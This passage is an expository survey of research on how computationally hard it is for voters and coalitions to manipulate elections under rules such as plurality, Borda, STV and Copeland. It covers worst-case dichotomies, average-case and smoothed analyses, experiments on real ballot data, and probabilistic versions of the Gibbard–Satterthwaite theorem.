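The last column is about a coalition that only wants to stop a certain candidate, h, from winning. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that this is computationally easy under Borda, Copeland and maximin, even when votes are weighted. For each rival, the coalition checks what happens if all its members rank that rival first and h last. If none of these m − 1 attempts defeats h, nothing will, because no other ballots could give the rival a higher score or h a lower one.

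### Which scoring rules are hard

Plurality, veto and Borda are all scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. *Dichotomy for Voting Systems* (Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2005) determines exactly which scoring rules are hard for a weighted coalition to manipulate. Let α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ be the points for first place, second place and so on. The manipulation problem is in P if α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ, and NP-complete otherwise.

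The property that makes a rule hard to manipulate is called "diversity of dislike". If every place below the first is worth the same, each member of the coalition ranks p first and has nothing else to decide. If the lower places differ in value, the coalition also has to choose which rivals get the larger scores. The proof builds an election in which two rivals are so close to p that the coalition must divide its weight evenly between them, as in the veto example. Extra voters keep all the other candidates out of contention.

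Adding the same number to every αᵢ, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the winner. So the only easy rules are plurality, versions of plurality with shifted or rescaled αᵢ, and the trivial rule under which all candidates always tie. Plurality is one of the most widely used voting rules, and this kind of hardness does not protect it.

Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra also found a technical mistake in Conitzer and Sandholm's earlier proofs, which used large crowds of equal voters where they needed a single heavy voter. A number with 100 digits would require about 10¹⁰⁰ voters, too many for a fast translation to list. Replacing each crowd with one voter of the same total weight repairs the proofs.

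*Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) proves that when votes are unweighted, manipulation is in P for every scoring rule that uses a constant number of different point values, however many candidates there are. Veto therefore becomes easy to manipulate, since it uses only two values, but the result does not cover Borda, which needs a new value for every extra candidate. The paper conjectures that no clean line separates the easy rules from the hard ones when votes are unweighted.

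### Breaking ties

A single voter can change the result only when an election is nearly tied, so how a rule breaks ties can greatly affect how hard it is to manipulate, as it did for Copeland's rule.

In *Ties Matter*, Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon examined how tie-breaking affects the greedy algorithm. The algorithm still works, with a small adjustment, if ties are broken by a fixed order of candidates. But if the winner is drawn at random from the tied candidates, the manipulator's ranking is no longer enough to determine the best ballot. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c might be able to turn a win for b into a tie between a and c, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the voter values each candidate. The researchers therefore gave the manipulator a numerical value for each candidate and found, for every scoring rule, a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the ballot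 with the best average result.

But other tie-breaking rules make Borda, maximin and Copeland NP-hard for one voter to manipulate, even if the rule is quick to compute and depends only on which candidates have tied, not on the ballots. The manipulator may be able to bring about exponentially many different ties, and has to find one that the rule resolves in favour of their preferred candidate, p. Plurality remains easy to manipulate under any such rule, because each ballot gives a point to only one candidate and so can produce few different ties.

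Hardness can also depend on how a voting rule scores tied head-to-head contests. Conitzer and Walsh describe manipulation of Copeland's rule by a weighted coalition when there are three candidates. If the coalition wants candidate p to be the only winner, the problem is NP-hard when a tied contest is worth 0 points and in P when it is worth more. If the coalition is content for p to share first place, the problem is in P when a tied contest is worth a full point and NP-hard otherwise. This detail seems unlikely to affect how often real voters manipulate, which is a reason not to read too much into the classification. STV's hardness is less sensitive to how ties are handled, because it can be proved using only elections without ties.

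### When voters' preferences lie along a line

The proofs so far rely on elections with carefully chosen, often strange ballots. Bartholdi and colleagues had conceded that real preferences might have structure that makes manipulation easier. In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) studied the best-known such structure, single-peaked preferences. Candidates are ordered along a line, such as the political spectrum, and on each side of their favourite, voters prefer closer candidates to more distant ones. In the paper's model, everyone knows this order, and the manipulators' ballots must also fit it.

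The veto rule becomes easy for weighted coalitions to manipulate when all preferences are single-peaked. Only the two candidates at the ends of the line can then come last on anyone's ballot. With three or more candidates, nobody ranks the ones in the middle last, so p can win only if nobody outside the coalition ranks p last. The election built from the partition problem cannot arise, because it needs some voters who rank a last, some who rank b last and some who rank c last.

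Borda with three candidates also becomes easy. If p is in the middle, every ballot gives p at least 1 of its 3 points, so at most one rival can be ahead of p, and the coalition ranks that rival last. If p is at one end, the only single-peaked ballot with p on top ranks the middle candidate second, so the coalition has no choice to make.

Other hardness results survive. Manipulation by a weighted coalition is still NP-complete under Borda with four candidates, and Walsh had shown in 2007 that it remains NP-hard under STV with three. It also remains NP-hard under the three-candidate rule that gives 3, 1 and 0 points. For example, suppose the coalition wants p, the middle candidate, to win, and one voter of weight 5K votes a p b while another of weight 5K votes b p a. Both rivals then have 15K points and p has 10K. A coalition of total weight 2K that ranks p first brings p to 16K, so each rival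 can gain at most K without overtaking p, and the coalition must again split its weight evenly. Under Borda's 2, 1 and 0, the same two voters would give each candidate 10K points.

Faliszewski and colleagues extended this comparison to every scoring rule for three candidates. When scores are shifted so that last place gets zero points, the problem is NP-complete if second place gets more than zero but less than half as many points as first place, and in P otherwise.

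They also found that adding candidates can make manipulation easier. Under a rule in which each voter votes against three candidates, the weighted manipulation problem for single-peaked voters is in P with three or four candidates, NP-complete with five, and in P again with six or more. Without the restriction to single-peaked preferences, it remains NP-complete with five or more candidates.

A single-peaked electorate could remove any reason to vote dishonestly by electing the median voter's favourite, but Faliszewski and colleagues reply that organisations normally settle on a voting rule in advance and cannot change it whenever their voters' preferences happen to be single-peaked. They also acknowledge that the model is extreme, since many elections involve several issues and even a single-issue electorate will have some mavericks. Their results show that some of the hardness depends on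 combinations of ballots that a single-peaked electorate would never produce, but they do not show that real elections are easy to manipulate.

### Pre-rounds and hybrid rules

If small details can make a rule hard to manipulate, a designer can add them on purpose. Conitzer and Sandholm had software agents in mind when they wrote *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (2003). An expert can write a program for strategic voting once and copy it to any number of agents, including those that vote on behalf of unsophisticated people.

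One way to build hardness into a voting rule is to add an elimination round before it. The organisers pair up the candidates, and the loser of each head-to-head contest drops out. The original rule then picks a winner from the survivors, using the same ballots. Plurality, Borda and maximin are all easy for a single voter to manipulate, but the extra round makes manipulating them NP-hard.

The proof for plurality adapts the one for second-order Copeland, which translates a logic formula into an election. The two candidates for each variable meet in the pre-round, and the manipulator's ballot determines which one survives and therefore whether the variable is true or false. If the formula has 10 clauses, p has 42 first places in the main round and each clause candidate has 40. For each clause, four more voters rank the candidates who would make it true above the clause candidate. The clause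 candidate gets these four votes only if all of those candidates are eliminated, and it then beats p by 44 to 42. So p wins exactly when the manipulator's ballot gives the variables values that make every clause true.

The timing of the draw changes the level of difficulty:

- If the organisers publish the pairings before anyone votes, manipulation is NP-hard.
- If they draw the pairings at random after the vote, it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem in NP.
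- If they alternate between drawing pairings and collecting parts of the ballots, it is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

A proof that P equals NP would not automatically make #P-hard or PSPACE-hard problems easy. But when the random draw comes after the vote, much of the extra difficulty lies in computing exact probabilities, which manipulators do not need. They can estimate how well a ballot will do by simulating a few thousand draws, although they still have to decide which ballots to test.

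Elkind and Lipmaa generalised the idea in *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation*. Their hybrid rules run some steps of one voting rule to eliminate candidates and then apply a second rule to those who remain. The pre-round is one example, and STV is another, since it amounts to running plurality repeatedly and removing the last-placed candidate each time.

A hybrid of Borda with itself is NP-hard to manipulate, although Borda alone is easy for one voter to manipulate. The first phase removes the candidates with the lowest Borda scores, and the second recalculates the scores of the rest. The manipulator's ballot can determine which candidates survive the first phase. The proof arranges the other votes so that the manipulator's preferred candidate wins only if the survivors correspond to a solution of the 3-Cover problem, which Bartholdi and Orlin had used in their proof for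 STV.

Some combinations of voting rules don't make manipulation hard. If plurality comes first, the manipulator can influence the eliminations only by choosing whom to rank first. That leaves m options to try, one for each candidate, and if the second rule is Borda, maximin or plurality, manipulation remains computationally easy.

These changes also affect who wins. Elkind and Lipmaa point out that with a pre-round, a candidate can win even though every voter prefers the same rival, who was eliminated after an unlucky draw. Their hybrid of Borda with itself avoids this. A random draw also gives the officials who conduct it a chance to influence the result. Elkind and Lipmaa (2005) addressed this with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

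Like the original theorems, these results all concern the worst case and require a growing number of candidates. Elkind and Lipmaa left open how to design rules that are hard to manipulate on average, and noted that even choosing the distribution of preferences to average over is difficult.

### Computation and the revelation principle

Economists who design auctions, voting rules and other mechanisms have a standard reason not to rely on computational hardness. The revelation principle holds that if a mechanism leads to a good outcome when everyone acts strategically, another mechanism leads to the same outcome when everyone tells the truth. In the second mechanism, people report their preferences, and the mechanism computes each person's best strategy in the first and plays it for them. If the designer can get the same outcome from honest reports, there seems to be no reason to use a mechanism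 that rewards lying.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, argued that the principle assumes people can always work out their best strategy. If they cannot, a mechanism that rewards lying may do better than every truthful one. This is the strongest argument for building in hardness.

Their example, as restated in Othman and Sandholm's *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, involves a manager who needs a team of a certain size. The team can either include people who are friends with one another or have no friends in it. The manager gets 1 unit of benefit from a team without friends and 0 from a team with friends. A manager who prefers one kind of team gets 3 more units if that kind is chosen. The head of human resources gets 2 units from a team with friends. The designer wants to maximize the total benefit.

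For a manager with no particular preference, a team with friends would give a total of 2 and a team without friends a total of 1, but the manager personally does better with a team without friends. The best truthful mechanism must give a team without friends to managers who really prefer one, since that produces a total of 4. If it gave the indifferent manager a team with friends, that manager would falsely claim to prefer a team without them. It therefore gives the indifferent manager a team without friends too, for a total of 1.

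Now suppose the mechanism gives indifferent managers a team with friends anyway. An indifferent manager gains by lying, but the lie works only if the manager puts together a team in which no two people are friends. In a large organisation, that is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. The total is 1 if the manager finds such a team, the same as under the truthful mechanism, and 2 if the manager fails, so the designer cannot lose by switching and may gain.

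*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) presents a general model of games in which computation reduces a player's payoff. In this model, telling the truth may not be anyone's best strategy if communicating all of one's private information takes too much effort. Some widely used mechanisms also do not reward honesty. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021) mentions first-price auctions and the auctions that sell advertising next to search results. Their success shows that truthfulness isn't essential in practice, but it doesn't show that computational hardness is why they work.

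Othman and Sandholm then showed that a designer can expect such a gain only under narrow conditions. They required that the mechanism match the best truthful one when everyone lies optimally and do strictly better whenever anyone fails to. They proved that this is impossible if any participant has two or more possible sets of preferences that call for different lies leading to different outcomes. Suppose someone of type A does best by reporting X, and someone of type B by reporting Y. If type A mistakenly reports Y, that person is no better off, so the rest of the designer's objective must be higher under Y than under X. If type B mistakenly reports X, the same reasoning requires it to be higher under X than under Y, which is a contradiction.

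People who fail to find the best lie will not necessarily tell the truth. They may submit their best guess at a good lie, and the designer cannot easily predict how that will affect the outcome.

Othman and Sandholm consider their result less discouraging for voting than for other mechanisms, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no acceptable voting rule is truthful. A designer therefore gives up little by accepting a manipulable rule. Whether making manipulation computationally harder helps depends on how often voters in real elections fail to find a manipulation, and on how they vote when they fail.

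## Hard in the worst case but usually easy

The 1989 proposal needs average-case hardness, meaning that every fast algorithm for finding a false ballot fails on a substantial share of elections drawn from a stated probability distribution. NP-hardness is not enough, because it does not determine how often the search fails.

How often a rule is hard to manipulate depends on the probability distribution over elections. If nearly all the probability falls on elections in which the voters agree, nobody can change the result, and the manipulation problem is easy under any sensible rule. So no sensible rule is hard to manipulate under every distribution. If all the probability falls on elections that defeat a particular algorithm, that algorithm always fails. A claim that a rule is "usually" hard to manipulate therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the distribution.

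Researchers who doubted the proposal mostly chose simple distributions. The most common is impartial culture, which assumes that each voter's ranking is drawn independently and that all rankings are equally likely. Real electorates do not fit this assumption, but Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) explain in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that it is still worth studying, because if manipulation is easy under impartial culture, any proof of average-case hardness has to exclude that distribution, probably through an unnatural technical assumption.

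### Algorithms for NP-hard rules

Conitzer and Walsh point out that a manipulator facing an NP-hard rule can use either a method that always gives the right answer but is sometimes slow, or one that is always fast but sometimes wrong.

For STV, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang devised a method that always gives the right answer. It simulates the count round by round, leaving the manipulator's ballot blank until it matters. In each round it finds the candidate who would drop out on the other ballots alone. It then explores both of the manipulator's options, which are to let that candidate go or, if one vote is enough, to save the candidate and force out someone else. After a rescue, the ballot stays with the rescued candidate until that candidate drops out, so the manipulator has nothing more to decide until at least two candidates have gone. The number of branches for m candidates is therefore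 at most about the number for m − 1 plus the number for m − 2. The Fibonacci numbers follow the same rule, so each additional candidate multiplies the maximum number of branches by about 1.62.

For 10 candidates, 1.62 to the power m is about 125, compared with 3.6 million possible rankings. For 20 candidates, it is about 15,500, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The running time is this number multiplied by the number of voters. The bound still grows exponentially, reaching about 9 × 10²⁰ for 100 candidates.

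Coleman and Teague found a method for coalitions to manipulate STV that takes on the order of m!(n + mk) steps, where m is the number of candidates, n the number of voters and k the size of the coalition. For four candidates, 10,000 voters and a coalition of 100, that is about 250,000 steps. Checking every combination of ballots the coalition could cast would involve 5 × 10²⁴ cases.

Under Borda, the problem is NP-hard for two or more manipulators. Zuckerman and colleagues' greedy method always runs quickly but sometimes gives the wrong answer. The manipulators fill in their ballots one after another. Each ranks the favoured candidate p first and then the rivals in increasing order of their current scores, so the strongest rival gets no points from that ballot.

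The greedy method can fail even in a small election. Suppose p has 9 points, x has 12, y has 13 and z has 14, and p wins ties. Two manipulators can bring p to 15. Under the greedy method, the first votes p x y z, which leaves all three rivals on 14. The second must then give one rival 2 points, and that rival beats p with 16. The two manipulators could have made p win with the ballots p x z y and p y x z, which bring every rival to exactly 15. With a third manipulator, the greedy method succeeds, giving p 18 points and each rival 16.

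The method needs at most one more manipulator than the smallest coalition that could succeed. When it finds winning ballots, they do win, and it can fail only when the coalition is exactly that smallest size. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe this as a "window of error" one manipulator wide. Under most plausible distributions, few elections should fall inside it.

Other scoring rules have a weaker guarantee. Xia and colleagues adapted a method from job scheduling that may need up to m − 2 extra manipulators. For Borda, Walsh and colleagues tried two more greedy methods. They could not prove any guarantee for these, but the methods found the smallest possible coalition in the vast majority of randomly generated elections.

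### Experiments on STV and veto

Walsh ran the recursive method on uniformly random votes, correlated votes and votes sampled from real elections, with up to hundreds of candidates, and found that STV was usually easy to manipulate. The method was far faster than the 1.62 bound, which applies when it branches at nearly every opportunity. It branches only when a single vote could change who drops out, and in a large electorate most rounds are not that close.

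Coleman and Teague's experiments, also on STV, had more mixed results. Relatively small coalitions could change the order of elimination in most cases, though this does not always change the winner. But a simple greedy heuristic failed to manipulate most of their random elections. So STV resists the crudest methods, and the manipulator needs a program like the recursive one.

Walsh also experimented with weighted coalitions under the veto rule, and there he did find hard cases, which arose when the votes were highly correlated and the election was "hung". His earlier *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) measured how much computation it took to decide them. But adding a single voter whose vote was independent of the others made the problem easy again.

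The election built from the partition problem helps explain why. The coalition's members had weights of 6, 10, 14, 16 and 26, and one outside voter of weight 35 ranked a last. To elect a, the coalition had to put a total weight of exactly 36 against each rival, b and c. Only 2 of the 32 ways of dividing its members between the two rivals achieve this. We can now add another outside voter, of weight 12.

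- If the new voter ranks b last, the coalition can put anything from 24 to 36 against b and the rest against c. Nine of the 32 divisions work.
- If the new voter ranks a last, a has 47 against it. Each rival would need at least 48, or 96 in total, and the coalition has only 72, so a cannot win.

In the first case the coalition no longer needs an exact split, and in the second a single addition is enough to decide the question. The NP-hardness proof depends on a balance so precise that almost any unplanned vote breaks it.

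These experiments cover two rules and the distributions that the researchers tried. Another rule might have no comparable shortcut, so several researchers looked for arguments that would apply to many rules.

### Conitzer and Sandholm's two conditions

In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm argued that no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate. They gave an algorithm that works for any rule whose winner is quick to compute, if the election meets two conditions.

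The algorithm starts by filling in the coalition's ballots arbitrarily and computing the winner, a₁. Then, for each other candidate a, it has every member of the coalition rank a first and a₁ last, and computes the winner again. With m candidates, it runs the voting rule just m times.

The first condition is a weak form of monotonicity. If the coalition can elect a candidate a, then ranking a first and a₁ last must at least stop a₁ from winning. The second condition is that exactly two candidates, a₁ and a₂, can win, depending on how the coalition votes. When the algorithm tries ranking a₂ first and a₁ last, the first condition ensures that a₁ loses, so a₂ wins because nobody else can. The algorithm therefore finds every candidate the coalition can elect.

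Few people would object to the monotonicity condition, but Faliszewski and Procaccia call the two-winner condition more controversial. Conitzer and Sandholm supported it with simulations in which coalitions that could change the result could usually choose between only two possible winners. But the simulations used particular distributions and small numbers of candidates. The condition also fails for a coalition large enough to elect any candidate, although such a coalition has little need for a sophisticated algorithm.

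### Junta distributions

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, took a more ambitious approach to the choice of distribution. They wanted a distribution that concentrates on hard elections, so that an algorithm that does well on it should also do well on gentler ones. They called such distributions juntas and required them to satisfy three basic conditions:

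- Hardness: the problem is still NP-hard when restricted to the instances that have positive probability.
- Balance: the probability that the answer is "yes" stays away from both 0 and 1, so an algorithm cannot succeed by always giving the same answer.
- Dichotomy: every instance of size n has either zero probability or a probability of at least 2 to the power −p(n), for some polynomial p.

They added two further conditions specific to voting. For scoring rules with a constant number of candidates, they then described a junta distribution of weighted elections on which a greedy algorithm rarely fails. The algorithm's probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as one over a polynomial in the size of the election.

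The weak point is the step from a junta to other distributions, which Procaccia and Rosenschein argued for informally but did not prove. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, showed that the three basic conditions are not enough to justify this step. They applied the conditions to satisfiability, the logic problem behind the 1989 proof, and found a junta on which a fast algorithm almost always gives the right answer. If success on a junta carried over to other distributions, satisfiability would be easy under essentially every natural distribution, which few experts believe.

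Such a junta is easy to construct. For each length n, one obviously satisfiable formula and one obviously unsatisfiable formula each get nearly half the probability, and all other formulas of that length share the remainder, say 1/n², equally. Every formula has positive probability, so the problem is as hard as before. The answer is "yes" about half the time, and no probability is too small. But an algorithm that recognises the two special formulas and answers "no" to everything else errs with probability at most 1/n².

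Erdélyi and colleagues noted that this does not refute anything in the original paper, because Procaccia and Rosenschein had extra conditions for voting and expected other problems to need extra conditions too. Still, the objection reduces their theorem to a result about one distribution. The later guarantee for Borda is more convincing because it describes the elections on which the greedy method can fail, so readers can judge how often those are likely to occur.

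Erdélyi and colleagues also objected to the term "average-case complexity". Complexity theorists normally use it for average running time, whereas the junta results concern how often an algorithm is right. The two can differ enormously. If a program takes 10³⁰ steps on one election in a million and one step on every other, its average is about 10²⁴ steps, but a user who stops it after a second almost always gets an answer. The frequency of success is more useful to a manipulator, who loses little if a search fails.

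### The square-root threshold

A second 2007 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein led to a simpler argument. They showed that for scoring rules one can usually guess whether a coalition will succeed from its size alone. When the coalition is much smaller than the square root of the number of voters, it almost never has a successful manipulation. When it is much larger, it almost always has one. Xia and Conitzer extended the result to "generalized scoring rules", a class that includes STV, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and nearly every other common rule. (Dodgson's rule is an exception.)

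The square root comes from how random differences add up. Under Borda with three candidates and impartial culture, each voter shifts the gap between two given candidates by 1 or 2 points in either direction. The shift has a mean of zero and a variance of 2, because four of the six rankings shift the gap by ±1 and the other two by ±2. Variances of independent votes add, so with n voters the gap has a variance of 2n and a standard deviation of √(2n). With 10,000 voters, the typical gap is only about 141 of the 30,000 points handed out, because most of the votes cancel out.

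A coalition's points add up because its members all favor the same candidate. Suppose they all rank p first, and half rank one rival last while the other half rank the other rival last. Each ballot gives p 2 points and each rival an average of half a point, so p gains an average of 1.5 points per ballot on each rival.

| Coalition facing 10,000 other voters | Points gained by p on each rival | Share of the typical gap |
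|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | about a tenth |
| 100 | 150 | about the same |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | more than ten times |

A coalition of 10 can gain at most 20 points on a single rival, even if all 10 members rank that rival last. Only about 6 percent of these elections have p losing by 20 points or less, so someone who always answers "the coalition cannot change this" will be right about 94 percent of the time without doing any computation. A coalition of 1,000 doesn't need to compute anything either, because the even split described above almost always wins.

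The threshold makes computational hardness much less relevant. Hardness protects an election only if a winning set of ballots exists and is difficult to find. Small coalitions rarely have such a set, while large ones can almost always find one easily.

Half of this result predates the debate about computation. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) reports that Peleg remarked in a footnote in the 1970s that, under a broad class of rules, coalitions much smaller than the square root of the number of voters are almost always powerless.

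The argument assumes that the candidates are about equally popular. If voters favour x over p by a tenth of a point on average, x leads by about 1,000 points among 10,000 voters, and p needs a coalition whose size is proportional to the electorate. But a coalition of 100 then has practically no chance, so the answer is easier to guess.

### Coalitions near the threshold

That leaves coalitions of about c√n voters, for some constant c. Mossel and colleagues studied them under four assumptions: the number of candidates is fixed, the rule treats all voters alike, the votes are independent draws from one distribution that gives every ranking some minimum probability, and every candidate has at least some minimum chance of winning.

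Their first theorem is that a given coalition of c√n voters can elect any candidate with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if c is large enough.

1. For a candidate a, count how many ballots would have to change before a won. Changing one ballot changes this count by at most one, so a standard inequality implies that the count rarely strays from its average by more than a few times √n.
2. The count is zero whenever a wins, which happens with at least some minimum probability. The average must therefore be at most a constant times √n, and nearly every election is within that distance of a victory for a.
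3. The rule treats voters alike, so it doesn't matter who changes their ballots, only how many voters there are with each ranking. A somewhat larger coalition almost always contains enough voters of each kind to make all the changes itself.

The constant in the theorem is very large. For three equally popular candidates and a 90 percent chance of success, the formula gives c ≈ 386, so the coalition would outnumber the electorate unless there were at least about 149,000 voters. The Borda calculation suggests that a coalition of a few times √n voters is enough. The theorem needs a larger constant because it covers every rule that treats voters alike, however strange. It also shows only that winning ballots exist, not how to find them.

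The second theorem shows that, for generalized scoring rules, the limiting probability of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c increases from zero. Walsh had seen curves of this shape in his experiments on veto and STV.

Mossel and colleagues argue by analogy that the smoothness is a sign that manipulation is easy in practice even at the threshold. In many hard problems, the hardest random instances cluster around a point where the probability of a "yes" answer changes abruptly. Smooth transitions often occur in problems with fast algorithms, such as colouring a network with two colours so that no neighbours match.

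This is suggestive at best, because a smooth curve shows how often the answer is "yes" but doesn't directly measure how long it takes to find the answer. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of candidates, and the unweighted problem was already in P in that case. Walsh's experiments are stronger evidence about the threshold, because his programs solved problems there with little difficulty except in hung elections.

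### Smoothed analysis

Most of these results assume that voters are independent and statistically alike. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced in 2004, relaxes that assumption. An imaginary adversary picks the worst possible input, and the analyst adds slight random noise and studies how an algorithm performs on the result. If an algorithm is slow only on inputs that become easy after a little noise, users are unlikely to encounter them. According to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), Xia and, independently, Baumeister and colleagues brought the idea to voting theory in 2020.

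In Xia's model, an adversary has a set of probability distributions over rankings and assigns one to each of n voters. The distributions can differ between voters, and each voter draws a ranking at random from their own. For a fixed number of candidates and a coalition of at most B voters, Xia proved that under the adversary's best assignment, the probability that the coalition can manipulate the election is on the order of B/√n until it levels off at a constant. This holds for STV, Borda, Copeland, maximin and many other rules. With 10,000 voters, each extra coalition member adds roughly one percentage point to this probability, multiplied by a constant that depends on the rule and the distributions.

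The result requires that some mixture of the available distributions be uniform. In one of Xia's examples, each voter ranks three candidates according to one of two distributions. The first gives a probability of 1/4 to each of three rankings and 1/12 to each of the other three, and the second swaps these probabilities. Every voter is biased, but if half the voters follow each distribution, the biases cancel out and the election is close. If every mixture has a clear winner, a small coalition's chance of success shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

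Xia also considered a second adversary, who can alter a fixed fraction of the ballots after seeing them. With this adversary, even a single manipulator's chance of success does not shrink toward zero as n grows. One percent of a million ballots is 10,000, ten times the square root of a million, so the adversary can create a near-tie in most elections, which the manipulator can then break.

Xia also proved that, for scoring rules other than veto, the chance that a coalition can elect the last-place candidate is of the order of (B/√n) to the power m − 1. With three candidates, 10,000 voters and a coalition of 10, that is about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 for changing the winner at all, again ignoring constants. So a small coalition that can change the result can usually elect only one other candidate, as Conitzer and Sandholm supposed in their two-winner condition.

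These theorems concern how often a manipulation exists, not how long it takes to find one. The hidden constants may also grow exponentially with the number of candidates, and manipulating STV is NP-hard because that number can grow. Smoothed analysis therefore strengthens the case for the square-root threshold, but it does not prove that finding a manipulation is easy when there are many candidates.

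### Manipulation in real ballots

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, tested a wide range of rules on real preferences. One dataset has 11,215 profiles based on Netflix film ratings and the other has 10,044 based on political elections, each with 3 to 11 candidates. The profiles are less varied than these numbers suggest, because Durand generated them by randomly perturbing 2,243 and 162 originals, respectively. A profile counts as manipulable if some group of voters, of any size, could change their ballots to get a winner they all prefer.

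Among profiles with at least five candidates, Durand's software left few undecided. The undecided share was highest for Dodgson's rule, at about 5 percent, followed by Copeland on the election data, at 4 percent. It was very small for rules such as ranked pairs, which is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate.

To explain the differences between rules, Durand used a model in which a fraction θ of the voters share one ranking and the rest vote at random. Each rule has a critical value of θ. A large electorate is almost certain to be manipulable by some coalition if θ is below that value, and almost certain not to be if θ is above it. The next table lists the critical values for five candidates alongside the hardness results that Conitzer and Walsh collect. Plurality with runoff holds a final contest between the two candidates with the most first-place votes, and Baldwin's rule repeatedly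 removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

| Rule | Critical θ, five candidates | One manipulator, equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| STV | 0 | hard |
| Plurality with runoff | 0.09 | easy |
| Maximin | 0.14 | easy |
| Ranked pairs | 0.14 | hard |
| Baldwin | 0.20 | hard |
| Plurality | 0.23 | easy |
| Copeland | 0.25 | easy |
| Borda | 0.50 | easy |
| Veto | 1 | easy |

A low value means that a rule is safe even with little agreement among voters. The hard rules do fairly well, but maximin does exactly as well as ranked pairs, and on the real data the two rules' rates of manipulability differ by less than half a percentage point. Plurality with runoff does better than both in the model, although it is easy for one voter to manipulate.

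STV was the most resistant rule, with fewer than 12 percent of the Netflix profiles manipulable whatever the number of candidates. Durand attributes this to what he calls a super Condorcet winner, a candidate c who, in every group of k candidates that includes c, is the favourite of more than 1/k of the voters. To replace c with d, a coalition has to get c eliminated while d is still in the race. But the voters who like c best among the remaining candidates prefer c to d, so none of them will join. With k candidates left, c therefore keeps more than 1/k of the first places, which is above the average, so c cannot come last.

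Most of the elections in which STV is safe are safe because they have such a candidate. No set of false ballots would succeed in those elections, so even a coalition with unlimited computing power could not manipulate the result.

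## How often a random false ballot succeeds

Fast algorithms exist for manipulating STV, Borda and veto, but another voting rule, perhaps one not yet invented, might resist all such algorithms. Ruling that out takes a theorem about all voting rules. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan looked for such a theorem in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* by considering a manipulator who fills in a false ballot at random. If this manipulator succeeds fairly often under every acceptable rule, then no such rule can make every successful ballot hard to find.

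### Three candidates

Friedgut and colleagues draw a profile under impartial culture, pick a voter, and replace that voter's ballot with a random ranking. They then ask how likely the replacement is to give the voter a better outcome.

In the plurality election with three voters and candidates a, b and c from the start of the report, a voter can gain only if the three first choices all differ, so that a wins on the tie-break. This happens in two ninths of the profiles. A voter who ranks a last can then get a better result by putting their second choice first. At least one of the two voters who prefer b or c ranks a last in three quarters of these cases, so one sixth of all profiles (36 of 216) are manipulable. A random ballot from a random voter succeeds less often, with a chance of 2 in 81, or about 2.5 percent, because it has to come from a voter who can gain and have that voter's second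 choice on top.

Some rules are manipulable only very rarely because they are almost dictatorships, so the theorem has to exclude them. It does this using the distance between two rules, which is the share of profiles whose winner would have to change to turn one rule into the other. In the plurality example, the rule's distance from a dictatorship is 10/27, because the winner differs from a given voter's first choice in that share of profiles. Its distance from a rule that elects only a and b is 7/27, or about 0.26, because that is how often c, the least successful candidate, wins.

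The theorem covers every rule for three candidates that is at least ε away from all dictatorships and from all rules with only two possible winners. With n voters, a random ballot from a random voter succeeds with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a positive constant independent of the rule and n. For a neutral rule, which treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n.

The proof uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns procedures where society's ranking of any two candidates depends only on how each voter ranks those two. The theorem implies that such a procedure sometimes produces a cycle, with candidate a above b, b above c and c above a, unless it is a dictatorship or similarly trivial. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, calculates that under impartial culture, majority voting on each pair of three candidates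 produces a cycle in about 8.8 percent of large elections.

1. Fix how every voter ranks a against b, so that voters can only move c. Suppose that one voter moves c down and the winner changes from a to someone else. If the voter prefers the new winner, the move was a profitable lie. If the voter prefers a, moving c back up is a profitable lie for a voter whose true ranking is the new one. So if a rule has few manipulations, moving c rarely switches the winner between a and b.
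2. Build a pairwise procedure from the voting rule. It ranks a above b if a wins more often than b among all profiles with the same preferences between a and b. When the third candidate rarely matters, the rule's winner nearly always beats both rivals in this procedure, and cycles are rare.
3. Stronger versions of Arrow's theorem show that a procedure with few cycles is close to a trivial one. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to having only two winners, which contradicts the assumption.

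The constant C comes from a version of Arrow's theorem whose constant has ten million in the exponent, so the general bound is useless for any particular election. Friedgut and colleagues offer an alternative bound proportional to ε⁶/n⁶. They state its constant as about 10⁻⁸, but their derivation seems to give about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

The theorem does not bear directly on computational hardness, because with three candidates a voter has only six possible ballots. But Friedgut and colleagues conjectured that a similar result holds for any number of candidates, with a bound that shrinks at most polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates increase.

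### Four or more candidates

Isaksson and colleagues proved this for neutral rules. Suppose there are n voters and q ≥ 4 candidates, and the rule is at least ε away from every rule that depends on just one voter's ballot. Then the share of manipulable profiles is at least

10⁻⁴ ε² n⁻³ q⁻³⁰.

They need no separate condition about two-winner rules, because a neutral rule elects every candidate equally often.

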